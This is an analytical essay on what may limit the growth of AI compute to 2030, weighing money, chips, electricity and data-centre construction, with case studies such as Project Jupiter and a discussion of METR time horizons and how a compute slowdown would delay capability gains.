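So far, the leading labs haven't waited. The clearest example is OpenAI, which has committed about $750 billion despite heavy losses. Edelman and Ho based their 2.2× annual growth figure on OpenAI's compute spending, which rose from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to roughly $13 billion in mid-2025. Epoch AI's later data show that spending growing about 3× a year. At that rate, $15 billion of compute would become $1 trillion by mid-2029.

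This is only a partial test, because much of the capacity that opened in 2026 was already under construction when the article came out, and a slowdown in new orders would take a year or two to show. Oracle's promise that its capital spending will peak by mid-2028 is closer to the caution the article predicted.

### How long the largest sites take

According to Epoch AI, gigawatt sites take about 2.1 years to build, which is near the bottom of the range in the first table. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports build times from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

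Smaller data centres aren't much faster to build. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) says a typical one takes 18 to 24 months once the developer has its permits. The average American data centre building of 2026 has a capacity of 31 megawatts, according to *Goldman Sachs Forecasts 52 Gigawatts of US Data Center Power by 2028* (2026), from the news aggregator Head Topics. A gigawatt site is about 30 times that size but seems to take a few months longer, whereas adding a year for every tenfold increase in size would make the difference about a year and a half. A large campus consists of many similar buildings, and crews can work on several at once.

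Epoch AI counts from the start of construction, so these figures leave out the time a developer spends finding land and getting permits and power. That time may well increase with size.

Individual sites have also grown quickly. The table shows some of the record holders since 2024, based on Epoch AI's estimates. The estimate for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's newer dashboard.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
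|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon's New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | Amazon's New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta's Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 | 1.5 million |
| October 2027 (expected) | Google's Goodnight | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 (expected) | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 (expected) | Meta's Hyperion | 3.7 million |

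The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Around June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expected the record to return to its trend. Extending that trend gives about 5 million H100-equivalents for January 2028, so Hyperion would be roughly 30% below it, or four months late. The record would grow about 2.2× a year from Colossus 2 to Hyperion, compared with 3.3× since 2024.

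The slower growth may not mean much. The trend comes from only ten data points, and when Epoch AI varied them within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year. Total capacity can also keep growing while the largest site pauses. Epoch AI expected both Prometheus and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to reach about a million H100-equivalents by November 2026.

Hyperion is evidence against the lead-time rule. Edelman and Ho used it as an example of a slow project, with completion expected in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects completion about two years earlier, though Meta hasn't finished building it.

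### What delayed projects in 2026

Shortages of equipment and workers are the most common causes of delay, according to Goldman Sachs. Public opposition has also begun to delay projects. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, says local residents worry about water, energy bills and their quality of life.

Project Jupiter, Oracle's $165 billion campus in New Mexico, has faced nearly all the political obstacles at once. It is part of OpenAI's Stargate programme and should open in 2028. With 2025 chips, its planned 2.45 gigawatts could power about two million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025.

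To avoid waiting for the grid, Oracle chose fuel cells that run on natural gas. The cells need a 17-mile pipeline, and its expected completion has slipped from August 2026 to February 2027 (TradingPedia, *Oracle Moves to Limit Risk on Flagship AI Data Center*, 2026). In March, New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused to let the pipeline cross state land (Schulz, *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*, 2026). She refused again in July because of environmental concerns and the small revenue the state would get (D’Ammassa, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*, 2026).

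Opponents also went to court. An environmental law centre sued the county over the meeting where commissioners approved bonds for the project, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026). The New Mexico Supreme Court rejected two other challenges in September and let the permit process resume, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges, allows permitting process* (2026).

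A week later, Oracle sent the developer a *force majeure* notice, which invokes a contract clause for events outside a company's control. The notice could let Oracle suspend some payments if the site misses its 2028 opening. Oracle says the notice doesn't by itself establish a delay, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Data Center Delays Raise New Questions For ORCL, BE And APLD*.

In October, Oracle announced a new design for the fuel-cell plant that would cut emissions by about 35%, but the state then needed more time to review the air permit. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality* (2026) reports that the December hearing will probably move to 2027, while completed buildings stand without power. The next governor, Deb Haaland, plans to pause large data centre projects on her first day in office.

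Projects outside New Mexico face similar obstacles. Google halted work on two sites in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review, and permit delays have put a Microsoft project in Michigan in doubt, according to The Week's *Data centers*. On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. Those votes came too late to explain the 2026 delays, but they could restrict sites that developers hoped to start in 2027.

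Opposition to data centres had done little to reduce total construction by October. That month, CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* reported that Goldman considered the near-term effect of opposition limited. It also cited a June poll in which only 14% of Americans said they would support an AI data centre in their community. Developers can often build elsewhere, so opposition will matter more if places willing to accept data centres become scarce.

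Microsoft slightly cut its 2026 spending forecast because other companies delivered late. The Standard's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September instead of the $50 billion it had projected. Microsoft expects to get the missing capacity in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*, so most of this spending is only delayed.

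### Will only half of the planned capacity open?

In May 2026, Goldman Sachs expected about 60% of the data centre capacity scheduled for the next year, and roughly half of that scheduled for the next two years, to open on time. Some of the rest will open late, and some was never likely to be built, because developers apply in several regions and build only at the best site. In the past, about 72% of data centres scheduled for the next four quarters opened on time. The Week reported the estimate more dramatically, saying that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term.

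Goldman's forecasts of new capacity still rise steeply after allowing for these delays and cancellations. The table covers all American data centres. The figure for 2027 is the difference between the year-end totals in Goldman's October forecast. The figures for 2026 and 2028 are from its November note, as Head Topics reports it.

| Year | Capacity added (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.4 |
| 2025 | 8.5 |
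| 2026 (forecast) | 18 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 26 |
| 2028 (forecast) | 52 |

On Goldman's forecasts, yearly additions of data center capacity would grow about 1.8× a year between 2025 and 2028. The power needed for new chips would grow at the same rate if compute additions keep growing 2.5× a year and chips keep getting more efficient at their recent pace. Construction would therefore not slow the growth of compute before 2029.

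The figure for 2028 is the least certain. About half of the capacity expected that year isn't under construction yet, and a gigawatt site that starts in early 2027 would normally open in early 2029. If all of that half slipped past 2028, capacity additions in 2028 would be no larger than in 2027. Capacity additions would then grow by an average of 1.45× a year over the three years, enough for compute additions to grow about 2× a year.

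Delays also affect the growth rate of capacity less than the amount. Suppose schedules grow 1.8× a year and half of each year's scheduled capacity always opens a year late. The capacity opening each year would be 22% below schedule, as if everything were five months late, but it would still grow 1.8× a year. Growth slows only while delays are getting worse. If the share opening on time dropped from 72% to 60% in a year, that year's growth factor would fall from 1.8 to 1.5. It would fall less if late projects from the year before made up some of the difference.

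Other figures are worse. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the AI data centre capacity planned for America in 2026 would be late or cancelled (Sims, 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). Developers had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts, but only about 5 were under construction. The property company CBRE found that American capacity under construction fell in 2025 for the first time since 2020, from 6.35 to 5.99 gigawatts, according to Business Report.

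Both counts are hard to reconcile with Goldman's later figure. American data centre capacity grew nearly 30% between the start of the year and late November, according to The Business Times' *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power and gas demand*. That would be about 13 gigawatts, most of which must have been under construction when the year began. CBRE and Sightline probably missed many projects, though Goldman may also be counting some capacity that is not yet in use.

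### Can developers build faster?

SpaceXAI built the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes up to two years. But that phase needed far less power than a gigawatt, and the fastest gigawatt site in Epoch AI's data took just over a year. SpaceXAI has stayed unusually fast. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 had no working chips in early September 2025, 280,000 H100-equivalents by late October, and 1.5 million about a year later. If other developers could match this speed, large sites would take about half as long to build as they do now. This would be a one-time gain, and growth would return to its earlier rate once everyone built that fast.

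Building in phases also helps, because a lab can use the first buildings, and investors can see some results, before the last ones are complete. OpenAI's Abilene site had 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 and 510,000 in May 2026, about half of its planned total. Edelman and Ho allowed for phasing by choosing a lead time near the low end for very large sites. They also warned that developers may want to learn from the first buildings before starting the next, which would reduce the time saved.

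Developers can also start the slow, cheaper parts early. If buildings make up 35% of a one-gigawatt site's cost of $38 billion, a company can commit about $13 billion to them first and delay much of the decision about chips. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, made a similar point in July, saying that land and buildings are a smaller share of the cost and that the company can stagger both construction and the installation of chips (Asianet Newsable, *MSFT Stock Soars After Results*). This weakens the lead-time argument considerably, because investors can start the next site before they know what the last one will earn.

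While chips and memory are scarce, companies have to order them early as well, so a late building leaves expensive hardware idle. If compute per dollar keeps improving 49% a year, a chip that spends six months in a warehouse loses about 18% of its value. The Week relays a Bloomberg column's warning that first-time developers are building almost half of the American data center pipeline and may not deliver what they have promised.

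Governments could also shorten lead times, for example through the "AI Manhattan Project" that Edelman and Ho mention. President Trump took a milder step in July 2025, when he ordered faster federal environmental reviews for large data centres, according to *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, which is a weak source. But most of Project Jupiter's obstacles come from state and county authorities, and Trump's public support for Stargate hasn't removed them. An emergency programme would have to override such authorities, or guarantee returns so that investors had no reason to wait.

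Building data centres faster would not shorten the longest lead time in the first table, the four to five years for a new chip plant. Chipmakers also expand in steps and wait for evidence that demand will last, much as Edelman and Ho expect investors to do. By Edelman and Ho's estimate, a plant approved in early 2027 would open in 2031 or 2032. Until then, growth in chip output has to come from plants already under way, upgrades to existing ones, and better chips.

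## Which constraint matters most at each rate of growth?

Money, chips, electricity and construction time all limit how much compute the industry can add. How fast the industry tries to grow determines which limit it reaches first.

### Three paths to 2030

Suppose the compute that the world adds each year follows one of three paths from 2027 to 2030. On the first, additions grow 4× a year, as fast as OpenAI's compute grew up to the end of 2025. On the second, they grow 2.5× a year, the recent rate for chip sales. On the third, spending stays flat, and additions grow only because each dollar buys 49% more compute every year.

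Dividing the growth in additions by 1.49 gives spending growth of about 2.7×, 1.7× and 1× a year for the three paths. Each path starts from $1 trillion in 2027, Epoch AI's rough figure for AI capital expenditure that year.

| | 4× a year | 2.5× a year | Flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2028 | $2.7 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Spending in 2029 | $7.2 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $1 trillion |
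| Spending in 2030 | $19 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Share of world output in 2030 | 15% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Yearly revenue needed to cover four years of purchases | $6 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| New power needed in 2030 | 600 GW | 150 GW | 32 GW |

The shares assume that world output is $120 trillion in 2027 and grows 3% a year. The revenue row uses the earlier minimum of $200 billion a year for each trillion dollars of equipment, which leaves no margin for labs or cloud companies. The power figures assume that a trillion dollars buys 26 gigawatts (GW) in 2027, at $38 billion per GW, and that computing per watt then improves 1.4× a year.

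The world invests about a quarter of its output, so on the 4× path AI would take more than half of all investment by 2030. AI's customers would have to spend about a tenth of the total pay of the world's workers, which *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts at $60 trillion a year. That could happen only if AI were already doing a large share of the world's work. The path would also need more new power in 2030 than the 429 GW of generating capacity China connected in 2024.

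On the less extreme 2.5× path, generative AI revenue would have to grow about tenfold by the end of 2030, or 1.8× a year. The leading labs' revenue has recently grown faster than that, but the builders would have to borrow trillions of dollars before the revenue arrived.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If compute per dollar improved by only 30% a year, the historical rate according to Epoch AI, spending in 2030 would reach $29 trillion on the first path and $7 trillion on the second. The power figures may be only about half what they should be, because the chip counts behind the earlier electricity projections imply about 50 GW of new demand in 2027 instead of 26 GW.

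Long lead times make the fast paths even harder. If a large site takes two years to build, developers have to start the capacity for 2030 in 2028. On the 4× path, they would start eight times as much capacity that year as they finished, compared with about three times as much on the 2.5× path and only 13% more with flat spending. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a longer lead time of four to five years for chip plants, so a new plant had to be approved by 2026 to produce anything in 2030.

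### Flat spending still adds compute

In the earlier example of flat spending on chips, the world's stock of compute still grew almost sixfold in three years. Growth was fastest in the first year because the stock had tripled the year before, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old. The first year's additions were 1.49 times as large as that two-thirds, or 0.99 of the existing stock, so the stock almost doubled.

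With flat spending, the stock grows 2.0×, 1.7× and 1.6× in successive years. Over the full three years, it would grow 17× on the 2.5× path and 57× on the 4× path. If spending stayed flat after that, the stock's yearly growth would fall towards 1.49×.

The starting rate has already fallen slightly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6× in the year before November 2026. If growth starts at 2.6× a year instead of 3×, the stock of compute would still grow 5.3× in three years of flat spending.

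This arithmetic leaves out chip retirements, which matter little at first because few of the chips are old. Retirements would remove only about 2% of the stock by the end of the third year if chips last five years, and 18% if they last three.

With flat spending, a dollar might buy more than 49% extra compute for a while, because Nvidia would have to cut prices if buyers stopped competing for every chip. In the longer run, though, weak sales would give chipmakers less reason to invest in better products.

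### The lowest limit sets the pace

An AI chip adds usable compute only if someone can pay for it, a factory can make it and a finished site can power it. The compute added in a year is therefore limited by whichever of money, chip production and sites allows the least. Suppose buyers can afford 100 units of compute, factories can make 60 and new sites can run 80. Only 60 units are added, and doubling the number of sites would not change that. Making 50% more chips would raise factory output to 90 units, but the sites could run only 80, so the usable compute added would rise by a third and 10 units would sit unused.

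A Stanford course page says usable compute grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input. It identifies that input as energy, which it says grows 15% a year, and concludes that compute supply also grows 15% a year. Actual compute grew far faster, because an input can grow slowly for years without limiting compute if there is enough of it at the start. More efficient chips also provide more compute from the same amount of electricity.

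The next table estimates how fast compute additions could grow in 2027 and 2028 if each input were the only limit.

| Input | Growth in compute additions it would allow |
|---|---|
| Memory | 1.4× to 1.6× a year |
| TSMC's packaging plans | 2.1× in 2027, 1.8× in 2028 |
| American electricity | About 1.8× a year |
| American data centre construction | 2× to 2.5× a year |
| Money | 2.1× a year fairly easily, 2.5× until about 2028 |

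Every row except electricity comes from the earlier estimates. The memory figure would be higher if chips needed less memory for each operation. The electricity row uses a Morgan Stanley forecast, described in The Tribune's *AI race may depend more on access to power, infrastructure*. The bank expects American data centres to be 32 GW short of power through 2028, about 34% of what they need, even after workarounds such as on-site generation.

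That implies a need for about 94 GW of new power over 2026 to 2028, but developers can get only 62 GW. If compute additions grew 2.5× a year, the new power needed each year would grow 1.8×. On that path, if developers met the full need in 2026, new power could grow only about 1.3× a year in 2027 and 2028, which would limit growth in compute additions to about 1.8× a year. Power may be less of a constraint in other countries.

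Chips therefore look like the tightest limit for the next two years, with American electricity close behind. The estimates in the rows differ by less than their likely errors, so a modest surprise could change the order.

| Path | Tightest limit in 2027 and 2028 | In 2029 and 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | Chips, especially memory, with money short almost as soon | Money, with lithography also too scarce |
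| 2.5× a year | Chips, with American electricity close behind | Money from about 2029, and perhaps lithography by 2030 |
| Flat spending | Money | Money |

If spending stays flat, the physical limits mostly stop mattering. New power lines and chip plants might make compute cheaper, or help a particular company whose site is waiting for a connection, but they wouldn't relieve the main shortage, which would be money. On the faster paths, until new memory plants open, more investment mostly raises the price of memory, and compute additions will probably grow by about 2× a year or a little less.

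Lithography appears late in the table because chipmakers can still add machines for a few years. In March 2026, Patel estimated in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* how much AI capacity the world's EUV lithography machines could support. Making the chips for one gigawatt takes about 2 million exposures of a whole wafer. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year, so producing a gigawatt of chips each year takes about 3.5 machines.

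ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, and Patel expects it to make a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. The world would then have about 700 machines in 2030, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. The 2.5× path would use three-quarters of that capacity, or more than all of it if the higher power estimate is right. The 4× path would pass 200 GW in 2029. Patel thinks lithography will become the main limit in 2028 or 2029.

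His ceiling may be too low, because he left out improvements in the machines' speed and ASML has since announced an expansion for 2028. But the calculation shows that a supplier can delay everyone else even if it receives only a small share of the spending. At Patel's prices, 3.5 EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre that uses the chips they make costs about $50 billion.

### Why the scarcest input keeps changing

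Shortages are very profitable for suppliers, who respond by expanding. New packaging lines take months to build, data centres a year or two, and chip plants several years. The quicker suppliers catch up first, and the shortage moves towards whatever takes longest to build. According to Patel, the main shortage was packaging a few years ago, then power and data centres, and by early 2026 it had moved back to chips.

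Manufacturers now have to build new plants to make more AI chips. Patel says Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, so little production of phone and computer chips is left to switch to AI.

In *The Goal*, Nieboer, an energy analyst at the research company Enverus, compares the industry to the factory in Eliyahu Goldratt's novel of the same name. The factory's manager looks for the one machine that limits output, but once he speeds it up, another part of the line limits output instead. Nieboer expects chips to become easier to get and powered buildings harder.

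Companies can also spend money to ease one shortage, but this can worsen another. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, reports a suggestion from the research firm BloombergNEF that data centres short of power could replace old chips with newer ones. By the earlier figures, replacing H100s with GB200s would give about 1.5 times as much computing from the same electricity. But the owner would need more new chips and more money, and would give up chips that still earn rent.

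### How the shortage moved in 2026

In the spring of 2026, the evidence suggested that chips were the most important constraint. Ivan Chiam, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, said there weren't enough chips to fill the data centres under construction, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic began limiting access at busy times in March, and OpenAI shut its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for other work. In April, GitHub stopped taking new subscribers for its coding bot. Amazon had almost sold out of access to its Trainium2 chips, and customers had reserved much of the supply of Trainium4, which was not due until 2027.

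By July, attention was shifting to data centre sites. In *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, Hsiao (2026) reported that the developer QTS had cancelled its Digital Gateway project in Virginia, and suggested that land, power and local support might now matter as much as chips. In the autumn, Morgan Stanley warned that companies were making more chips than there were places to put them.

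Bryant cites a count by the research firm Currence that half of the large projects announced for 2026 had yet to break ground. He also notes that SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer, has contracts for 8.8 GW, much of it for OpenAI, but no data centre in operation. According to Wallstreetcn, Nvidia is guaranteeing $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments to help SB Energy build. Nvidia has also told investors that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could hurt its results. A chipmaker has little need to guarantee a customer's lease when demand for its chips far exceeds supply, so Nvidia probably expects a lack of sites to limit its sales at some point.

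There is less evidence that this had already happened by the end of 2026. Wallstreetcn reports that AI companies hold nearly $350 billion of assets that are not yet in use. That equals only about five months of the hyperscalers' spending, and sites take around two years to build, so the total is not strong evidence that equipment is sitting idle.

Nieboer argues that a true power shortage would leave chips in warehouses, which he has not seen. A shortage should also lower the value of older chips, which do less work per watt, but their owners were renewing contracts at higher prices. He wrote in an undated note that packaging was booked through mid-2026, so the note may predate the autumn warnings. But in October TSMC still described a large gap between supply and demand.

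A lack of sites might not leave many chips in warehouses. Amazon says it buys servers only a few months before a data centre opens, so it could postpone its orders if a building ran late. Chipmakers' deliveries would then slip before unused chips piled up. CNA's *Nvidia, Broadcom shielded as AI power crunch hits chip supply chain* reports that Morgan Stanley sees this risk mainly for makers of memory, optical parts and other components. The bank doesn't think Nvidia's or Broadcom's forecasts for 2027 are in danger.

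The spring and autumn warnings contradict each other less than they seem to, because Chiam was describing a shortage that was already affecting customers, while Morgan Stanley was forecasting the period through 2028. At the end of 2026, chips were probably still the tightest limit worldwide, but some buyers, including Microsoft, were already waiting for buildings.

### The 2024 forecast in hindsight

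*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examines whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year until the end of the decade. It estimates the largest training run each of four limits would allow in 2030.

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
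| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible under all the limits combined, with power the first limit and chips the second. Growth has so far stayed close to the study's projected path. At 4× a year, its 2024 figure of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would grow to about 1.2 × 10²⁷ by late 2026, which is close to the forum estimates for that year's largest models.

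The study's power estimate was much too low. It projected that American AI data centres would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030. AI data centres worldwide reached 30 GW at the end of 2025. If the United States had 60% of that, it had 18 GW, and Patel expected it to add roughly 20 GW during 2026. On those figures, America would pass the study's 2030 estimate during 2026, about four years early.

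The study based its estimate on forecasts from utilities and analysts at the time, roughly 15% growth a year for all data centres. It made what it called the conservative assumption that nobody would build beyond those forecasts. It also said that power might be "more malleable" than chip production, because the energy industry has more suppliers and could add 100 GW with three to five years' notice, and this has proved more accurate than its ranking of the constraints.

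Its chip forecast was closer. It predicted that production would grow 30% to 100% a year, limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and that wafers would stay fairly plentiful. TSMC's packaging capacity has since grown by nearly 100% a year, and packaging and memory were the main limits in 2025. The study did not predict how soon wafers would also become scarce. Its projection required the industry to be able to make about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, but chip sales would pass that number in 2028 even if their growth slowed to 2× a year from 2026.

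The study deliberately excluded the question of whether anyone would pay for such a run, although it estimated that the computers for one would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors have been willing to pay so far, but if the whole industry tried to grow 4× a year, it would run out of money well before 2030.

Data could also become a limit, which none of the three spending paths includes. The study estimated that all the text on the indexed web would support a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Starting from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, training runs would reach that size in about two and a half years if they grew 5× a year, or four and a half years at 2.5× a year. Images, video and AI-written text could extend the supply, and reinforcement learning depends less on existing text, so data was the most uncertain limit in the study.

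### Where forecasters disagree

The disagreement about electricity is mostly about 2028. Goldman Sachs's forecasts add up to 96 GW of new American data centre capacity from 2026 to 2028. Morgan Stanley's forecast, revised in late October, is that data centres will need 116 GW over those years and be 38 GW short, according to *Allarme di Morgan Stanley*, an article on the minor Italian site Scenari Economici. That leaves 78 GW, which is 18 GW less than Goldman's total. The gap is smaller than the capacity that Goldman expects in 2028 from projects that nobody has started building. If half of the capacity that Goldman expects in 2028 slipped to a later year, its total would fall to 70 GW, below Morgan Stanley's.

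Morgan Stanley also worries more than Goldman about political opposition. Scenari Economici reports that Morgan Stanley regards skilled workers as the real limit, because the American workforce can install only 10 to 20 GW of gas generation a year. If so, ordering more turbines wouldn't help much.

Morgan Stanley doesn't expect other countries to solve the problem either. The Tribune's *Morgan Stanley cuts US global computing share forecast to 55 pc* reports that the bank lowered its forecast of the American share of world computing from 60% to 55% but left its estimate of the power shortfall unchanged. The bank considers Europe short of power and slow to approve projects, and the Middle East too unstable. Patel argued instead in March that the United States could expand its power supply without much trouble and that chip supply would limit the industry.

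Other forecasters expect funding to be the main constraint. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that without such success, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until around 2050. That date is plausible if spending stays flat, because compute for a training run would then grow only 1.49× a year. A thousandfold increase would take about 17 years at that rate, compared with a little over four years at 5× a year.

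In *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, MacCarthy (2026) expects demand to fall short sooner. He accepts that data centres are scarce now but compares the boom to those in railways and internet networks, when investors built far more than customers would pay for. Bryant reports a more optimistic view, that the current bottlenecks help the industry by stopping it from building faster than demand grows. But the bottlenecks may only delay overbuilding, because many of the memory plants ordered during the shortage will open in 2028. If MacCarthy is right, that new supply could arrive just as buyers cut their orders.

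## How far would a slowdown delay more capable AI?

If shortages of chips or money slow the growth of compute, AI systems will keep improving but will reach each level of ability later. To estimate how much later, forecasters need a measure of ability that has risen along with compute for years. Most use METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans.

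### How METR measures the time horizon

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of these tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, defined the same way, is always shorter.

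A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but an agent with that horizon still fails some two-hour tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded on a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

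*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

The table's figures for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The other figures are METR's own.

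| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | about 16 hours | METR calls results above 16 hours unreliable |

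The intervals widen because the best models now solve nearly all of the tasks, so few tasks are left that show where they start to fail. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks, and GPT-5's rose by 55% when METR changed the set.

Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may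 come from the scale rather than from faster progress. The scale can't explain all of it, because the horizon kept doubling in under four months between o1 and Mythos Preview.

METR's newest update came out on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, judge that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker at the tasks requiring judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful.

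Horizons on real work are far shorter than those implied by benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Converting benchmark scores into METR-style horizons gives about nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap arises because METR's professionals are new to each task, while a company's own researchers know the project and may finish up to ten times as fast.

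OpenAI's *Research acceleration* has figures on how those shorter horizons are changing. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit the kind of curve METR uses to those points, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is fitted to only two points, but the results suggest that agents are improving at hard research tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones.

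### From compute to task length

Whitfill and colleagues, whose equation for algorithmic progress appeared earlier, built a model in November 2025 that turns a path for compute into a path for the time horizon. They start by assuming that the horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the level of algorithms A. The relationship is a power law:

Y = k × (A × C)^γ

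Here k is a constant, and γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. They estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the effective compute.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If "growth rate" means the logarithm of the yearly factor:

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

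Algorithms come from experiments. In the long run, their growth rate is λ/β times that of experiment compute, where λ is the payoff from more experiments and β is how fast ideas get harder to find. Finally, suppose that a lab devotes constant shares of its research and development (R&D) compute to training and to experiments. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, and the equation becomes:

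growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

The factors before the last term are constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, and halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon.

If λ/β is 0.95, the multiplier is 0.89, and compute growing 3.5× a year would double the horizon every seven and a half months, close to the long-run rate. A forecaster can use the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth without knowing γ, λ or β.

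Suppose R&D compute has been growing 3.5× a year while the horizon doubled every seven months, and compute growth then falls to 1.7×. The new doubling time is:

7 months × log 3.5 ÷ log 1.7 = 16.5 months

Going from one-week tasks to one-month tasks requires about two doublings in task length. That would take 14 months at the old pace and 34 months at the slower one.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

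If the power law is right, models built with the same algorithms should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, and newer algorithms should shift the line without changing its slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members differ in size but share a training recipe. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

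This gave 30 data points. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² of 0.906). The points levelled off somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which isn't the most efficient use of compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, which raised the R² to 0.949.

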